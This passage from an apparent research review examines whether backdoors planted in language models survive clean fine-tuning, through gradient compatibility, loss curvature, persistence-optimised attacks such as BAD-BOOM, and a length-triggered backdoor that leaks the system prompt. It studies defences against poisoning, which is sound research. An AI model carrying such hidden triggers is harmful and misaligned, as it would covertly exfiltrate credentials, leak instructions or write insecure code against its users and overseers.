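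Zhan and colleagues provide a more direct test, because they measured gradients with respect to the weights. Their measure, gradient compatibility, is the inner product divided by the length of g_trig. They computed it for the ordinary backdoors described earlier and for versions they had trained further to persist. They measured the success rates below after clean fine-tuning.

| Model | Ordinary: compatibility | Ordinary: success rate | Trained to persist: compatibility | Trained to persist: success rate |
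|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 3B | −0.121 | 8% | +0.001 | 21% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | −0.079 | 20% | +0.016 | 74% |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | −0.135 | 7% | +0.024 | 37% |

Among the ordinary backdoors, the one whose compatibility was least negative survived best. But it also had the lowest starting loss, so three models are not enough to separate the two influences.

The first equation predicts that clean training will strengthen a backdoor with positive compatibility, yet all three backdoors trained to persist lost much of their effect. The 30B model had the highest compatibility and the lowest starting loss of the three, but its backdoor survived only half as often as the 7B model's. Zhan and colleagues measured compatibility and loss before fine-tuning and on the attacker's own clean data, so the developer's data may have moved the weights in a different direction.

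The starting losses suggest that curvature caused much of the damage. For the ordinary 7B backdoor, L_trig was only about 0.00002, so the model gave the malicious command a probability above 99.99%. g_trig was therefore probably tiny too, which would make the first-order term too small to explain a fall from 100% to 20%. Zhan and colleagues did not measure the curvature, so this is an inference.

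They also compared many variants of one poisoned 7B model. Among variants with compatibility near zero, the weakest backdoors kept a success rate of 23% after clean fine-tuning, and the strongest kept up to 95%. Among variants of similar strength, those with higher compatibility generally survived better, though not in every case. This supports the idea that strength and compatibility both matter, but adjusting one also slightly changed the other.

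### BAD-BOOM and sharp minima

Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Broadening the Backdoor Basin*, studied the curvature part of this explanation. They planted backdoors in Qwen3-0.6B, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-1B using everyday instructions from Alpaca. When triggered, the models either insulted the user or refused to help. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on sentiment classification, mathematics problems or general instructions, none of which contained the trigger.

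An experiment on why ordinary backdoors disappeared measured a poisoned model's loss on triggered inputs as its weights were moved in two perpendicular directions. The loss was low only in a small area with steep sides. Even a modest drift during fine-tuning took the model out of that area, so fine-tuning could remove the backdoor without targeting it. *Flatness-Aware Sequential Learning Generates Resilient Backdoors* had earlier reported that fine-tuning defences, especially the more advanced ones, easily push poisoned models out of such regions.

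A map in two directions covers very little of a model with a billion weights, and other directions could look different. The attack itself is better evidence. Zhao and colleagues built a version of the backdoor, called BAD-BOOM, that lies in a broader and smoother minimum, and *Broadening the Backdoor Basin* reports that it kept a high attack success rate across all the models and later tasks. Changing the shape of the minimum changed persistence as the curvature term predicts. The method could also have affected the backdoor's starting strength or the direction of its gradient, so the result does not prove that curvature acted alone.

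Sharpness might also explain some of the disagreement between earlier experiments. Two backdoors with the same initial success rate can have very different curvature if the researchers used different optimisers or amounts of planting. The groups that re-tested the 2024 finding did not report curvature, so it is not yet known whether curvature explains their results.

P-Trojan, BAD-BOOM and the coding-agent experiments show that an attacker can optimise a backdoor for persistence before releasing a model. The attacker in these studies had no control over the later training, and in the main coding-agent test had no access to the developer's data either. Clean fine-tuning that removes an ordinary backdoor in an experiment may therefore work much less well against a careful attacker. Optimising for persistence did not guarantee it, since the 3B agent's backdoor still fell to 21%.

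### MetaBackdoor after an unrelated task

If the later task is unrelated to the backdoor, the two gradients may be nearly at right angles, and drift becomes the main threat to the backdoor. *MetaBackdoor* (Wen, Russinovich and colleagues, 2026) tested a case like this, with input length as the trigger. Once a prompt passed a set number of tokens, the model revealed its system prompt, the hidden instructions a developer gives it.

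Wen and colleagues planted the backdoor with CodeAlpaca, a collection of coding requests, and then fine-tuned the model to sort news articles by topic. Before this second stage, the model revealed its system prompt in every test once the input was three tokens past the threshold of 64. Afterwards, it did so in about 40% of tests. It classified 91.55% of news articles correctly, compared with 91.68% for a model without the backdoor, so a developer checking only the new task would not have noticed the backdoor. The model was probably Gemma-3-4B, because the 91.68% matches the figure they report for it elsewhere.

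The model lost more than half of its triggered behaviour when trained on an unrelated task. This fits the curvature account, but Wen and colleagues measured neither gradients nor curvature. The training was probably not completely clean either. A long news article can accidentally contain a length trigger, and articles in this dataset can run past 90 tokens, so the model may have seen many triggered inputs paired with an ordinary topic label. If so, the surviving 40% is more impressive, and the loss came partly from direct counterexamples.

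Later training cannot easily remove a model's ability to recognise a trigger based on word position, because a language model has to track where words appear in a text. The same may be true of triggers based on coding style. A good coding model has to detect the user's layout to match it, so clean training on code could preserve the model's ability to recognise a style trigger even while weakening the triggered behaviour.

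### Applying the account to insecure code

None of the payloads in these studies is insecure code, though some of the training data includes Python exercises and coding requests. Cui and colleagues used a refusal, and Zhao and colleagues used an insult and a refusal. Wen and colleagues used a leaked system prompt and, in other tests, wrong classifications and a harmful tool call. Zhan and colleagues used a command that sends a credentials file to an attacker.

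The equations should carry over, because they hold for any output whose probability the model can calculate. The prediction that clean examples do little when the model already handles them well should carry over too, and the model probably already handles Tran and colleagues' secure scripts well.

The sign of the inner product is much harder to predict for insecure code than for a refusal, because a vulnerable program consists mostly of ordinary, correct code, whereas a refusal shares almost nothing with a helpful answer. Suppose a program has 60 tokens, of which three make it vulnerable. A step of secure-code tuning might lower the loss on each of the other 57 by 0.002 and raise the loss on each of the three by 0.02. L_trig would fall by 0.054, which looks like a stronger backdoor, even though the three vulnerable tokens would have become jointly about 6% less probable. Researchers should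 therefore measure the loss on those tokens separately, or compare the probabilities of the safe and unsafe versions directly.

The choice of secure examples should matter too. Training on secure database queries is likely to lower the model's general preference for unsafe queries, as in the two-weight example, and so weaken an SQL-injection backdoor somewhat. Training on secure programs that don't use a database may have no such effect. But the CodeGen results raised the possibility that training on safe queries also makes the model more likely to write an unsafe query that closely resembles them.

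Nobody has measured the curvature of the loss around an insecure-code backdoor. Ordinary models can already write vulnerable code, so planting the backdoor may require only a small change to the weights. The new weights might stay in the broad, flat region the original model occupied, or a slight drift might undo the change. The printed line in CodeLlama doesn't settle which happens, because the model had no prior tendency to write that line.

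Reinforcement learning needs separate tests, because Zhan and colleagues say that their first-order account does not predict its effects. If the trigger never appears during training, the triggered behaviour cannot lower the model's reward. Drift could still weaken the backdoor, but Zhan and colleagues used a learning rate for reinforcement learning that was a hundredth of their fine-tuning rate, which may be why so little changed.

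A good test of the whole account would start with a model that has an insecure-code backdoor and a large trigger gap. Researchers could fine-tune separate copies of the model on everyday questions, general secure code and secure examples of the targeted tasks. For each dataset, they would calculate the inner product before training, measure the curvature along the path the weights took, and check whether the two together predicted the remaining gap. A company could not run the same calculation on a model it suspected of having a backdoor, because finding g_trig requires both the trigger and the attacker's output.
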